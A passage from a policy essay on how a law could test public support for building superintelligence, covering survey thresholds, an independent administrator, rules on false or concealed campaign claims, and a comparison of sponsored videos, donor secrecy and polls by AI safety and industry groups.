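The Statement on Superintelligence gives no figure for strong buy-in, so the law should set one before anyone sees a result. It should also specify who counts as the public, how to count people who are unsure, and how many surveys are needed. For example, it might require support from 60% of all adults in two surveys a year apart, with "not sure" counted as no. This would be enough on the loosest reading of buy-in, which is a headcount, but the stricter readings also require the survival check and fair campaign rules.

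Both sides already know that most Americans currently oppose building superintelligence, so neither can set the required level of public support without knowing how current opinion compares with it. Companies will want a low threshold and campaigners a high one. It would help if campaigners said what level of support would make them stop asking for a ban, and companies said what level of opposition would make them stop building. A group that won't name any figure is not really offering to let the public decide.

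The penalty for cheating also needs to be fixed in advance. If supporters of the ban cheat, cancelling the survey is not enough. A new survey should follow within weeks rather than a year, and the organisation responsible should pay a fine. The whole side should not be punished, because that would reward anyone who broke the rules while posing as their opponents.

### An administrator whom neither side pays

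Somebody has to run the survey and enforce the rules, and the FEC is an unpromising model. No party may hold more than three of its six seats, but most decisions need four votes. Weintraub and Broussard blamed a lack of consensus for its failure to cover influencers. An even split between the parties also would not represent both sides of this dispute, since each AI network supports both Democrats and Republicans.

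Many universities that could run the survey take money from AI companies or safety donors, so public funding is the better choice. The politicians who control that funding may owe their seats partly to one of the networks, but Congress could reduce their influence by approving the whole budget years ahead. Each side could then strike names from a list of qualified administrators, and a lottery could choose among the rest. Since either side might still reward a friendly administrator later, the winner should accept no job or grant from either for at least five years.

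### Should the rules judge what is true?

A rule that ignored the content of messages would treat a true warning about AI and an invented one alike, as long as the campaigners behind each named their donors. A rule against false claims would stop the invented warning, but it would need an arbiter whom both sides accept.

The case for a content-blind rule is that the campaigns disagree about what is true, and an official who could forbid false claims about superintelligence could settle the dispute before the public had heard it. One government might ban warnings of extinction as false, and the next might ban promises of cancer cures. Many of these claims are predictions, which no official can check yet.

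One reason to judge whether campaigners' claims are true is that a lie can undermine consent even if the liar gives his name. A rule that ignores truth also gives dishonest campaigners an advantage, because they can use whatever claim works best while honest ones have to stick to the facts. Perhaps scientists could judge the campaigns' claims about safety, since the Statement already relies on them to say whether superintelligence is safe. But many of the scientists who know most about the subject work for AI companies or depend on grants from safety donors.

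A mixed rule would penalise only concealed identity and demonstrable falsehood. Detecting a concealed identity requires no judgement about AI. The Federal Trade Commission gives the example of a trampoline manufacturer that runs a review site under the name of an independent institute. The site is deceptive however good the trampolines are. A demonstrable falsehood would be a statement about present or past facts that public records contradict and that the sponsor refuses to correct. "AI could kill everyone" and "AI will create millions of jobs" would both be allowed because they are about the future.

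This rule has two weaknesses. It allows statements that are true but misleading, which are probably more common than outright lies. It is also less strict on predictions than on claims about the present. This may help safety campaigners, because their central claim is a prediction, while people can check a company's statement that its current model passed a safety test.

The mixed rule is still the best of the three. It catches the clearest deception without appointing anyone to decide whether superintelligence is dangerous, and the survival check gives opponents a chance to answer misleading claims. US courts might not allow fines for political lies, since the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals in 2012. If they don't, the administrator could publish a correction and keep the false claim out of the survey materials.

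### Three pairs of cases

The table applies the standard to one example of each kind from each side.

| Case | Safety side | Industry side |
|---|---|---|
| Paid video | ControlAI's SciShow episode: undecided | Build American AI's Instagram post: failed at first |
| Anonymous donation | Public First Action's unnamed donors: fail | Build American AI's unnamed donors: fail |
| Commissioned poll | Future of Life Institute, February 2026: partial pass | TechNet, November 2025: partial pass |

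The Philadelphia Inquirer's account doesn't make clear whether the SciShow episode named ControlAI as its sponsor. If the episode clearly did, it meets that part of the standard. According to The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian account of WIRED's investigation, an influencer with 1.4 million followers marked her post for Build American AI as an advertisement but did not say whose. The post now names the group, but many of her followers had probably seen it before the name was added.

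Agencies also offered creators a script that began with the creator saying they had just learned how hard China was trying to overtake the United States in AI. A creator who already knew this, or who had learned it only from the script's author, would mislead viewers even if the sponsor's name was on the screen. The Federal Trade Commission's guides require endorsements to reflect the speaker's honest opinions and experience, and the standard should too. This requirement would apply equally to a ControlAI presenter who pretended to be frightened.

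Both sponsors would also have to name their large donors. ControlAI's *About Us* says it operates in the United States as a 501(c)(4), like Build American AI, so US law does not require either group to name those donors.

Public First Action and Build American AI both fail a standard that requires groups to name their donors, although the law lets both keep them secret. Transformer judges that Build American AI almost certainly has undisclosed donors. Build American AI's secrecy matters more for a test of public opinion, because the group spends its money on messages about AI rather than on candidates. Nobody outside the group knows how much of that money came from unnamed donors, so outsiders cannot tell which side hides more.

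The Future of Life Institute and TechNet both put their names to the polls they commissioned and published the wording, which meets the most basic requirements of AAPOR's code. Neither is known to have agreed its questions with opponents or to have published them before the interviews, and neither checked whether people would keep their opinions after learning who had paid for the campaigns. An opponent would have challenged wording such as the Institute's statements about human control and TechNet's "patchwork" of state laws.

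Even a strict code would not settle every dispute about what a poll shows. AAPOR requires pollsters to correct a client's factual distortions, but not necessarily differences of opinion about what the results mean. Max Tegmark, for example, used an earlier poll to claim that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. He could defend including people who were unsure on the grounds that they had not asked for a race, though a critic could object that they had not rejected one either.

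### Equal rules without equal budgets

The standard would stop AI companies and safety donors from deceiving people, but it would not stop one side from buying more advertisements. A trial can likewise be fair even if one lawyer has a larger staff, because the rules of evidence forbid both lawyers from inventing witnesses but don't limit how well either can prepare.

The Campaign Legal Center wants to go further than better disclosure and overturn the legal framework that allows unlimited election spending, because the money drowns out everyone else. But money helps less when the public has already turned against the group spending it. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races, and observers told him that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

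Equal budgets would also greatly restrict free speech. The government would have to assign every speaker to a side and silence everyone on that side once it had reached its limit. If each side could spend $50 million and the safety groups had used theirs by September, a nurses' union that wanted to warn about AI in hospitals would have to keep quiet in October. A small software firm on the other side would also have to keep quiet if industry had already spent its share.

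The US Supreme Court has rejected limits on independent political spending since 1976. In 2011 it struck down an Arizona law that gave publicly funded candidates more money when their opponents spent more. Congress could probably still give both sides a fixed amount of space in a pamphlet sent to every household, as some states do before referendums. The survival check would likewise give both sides equal time with the people whose answers count, without limiting what anyone says elsewhere.
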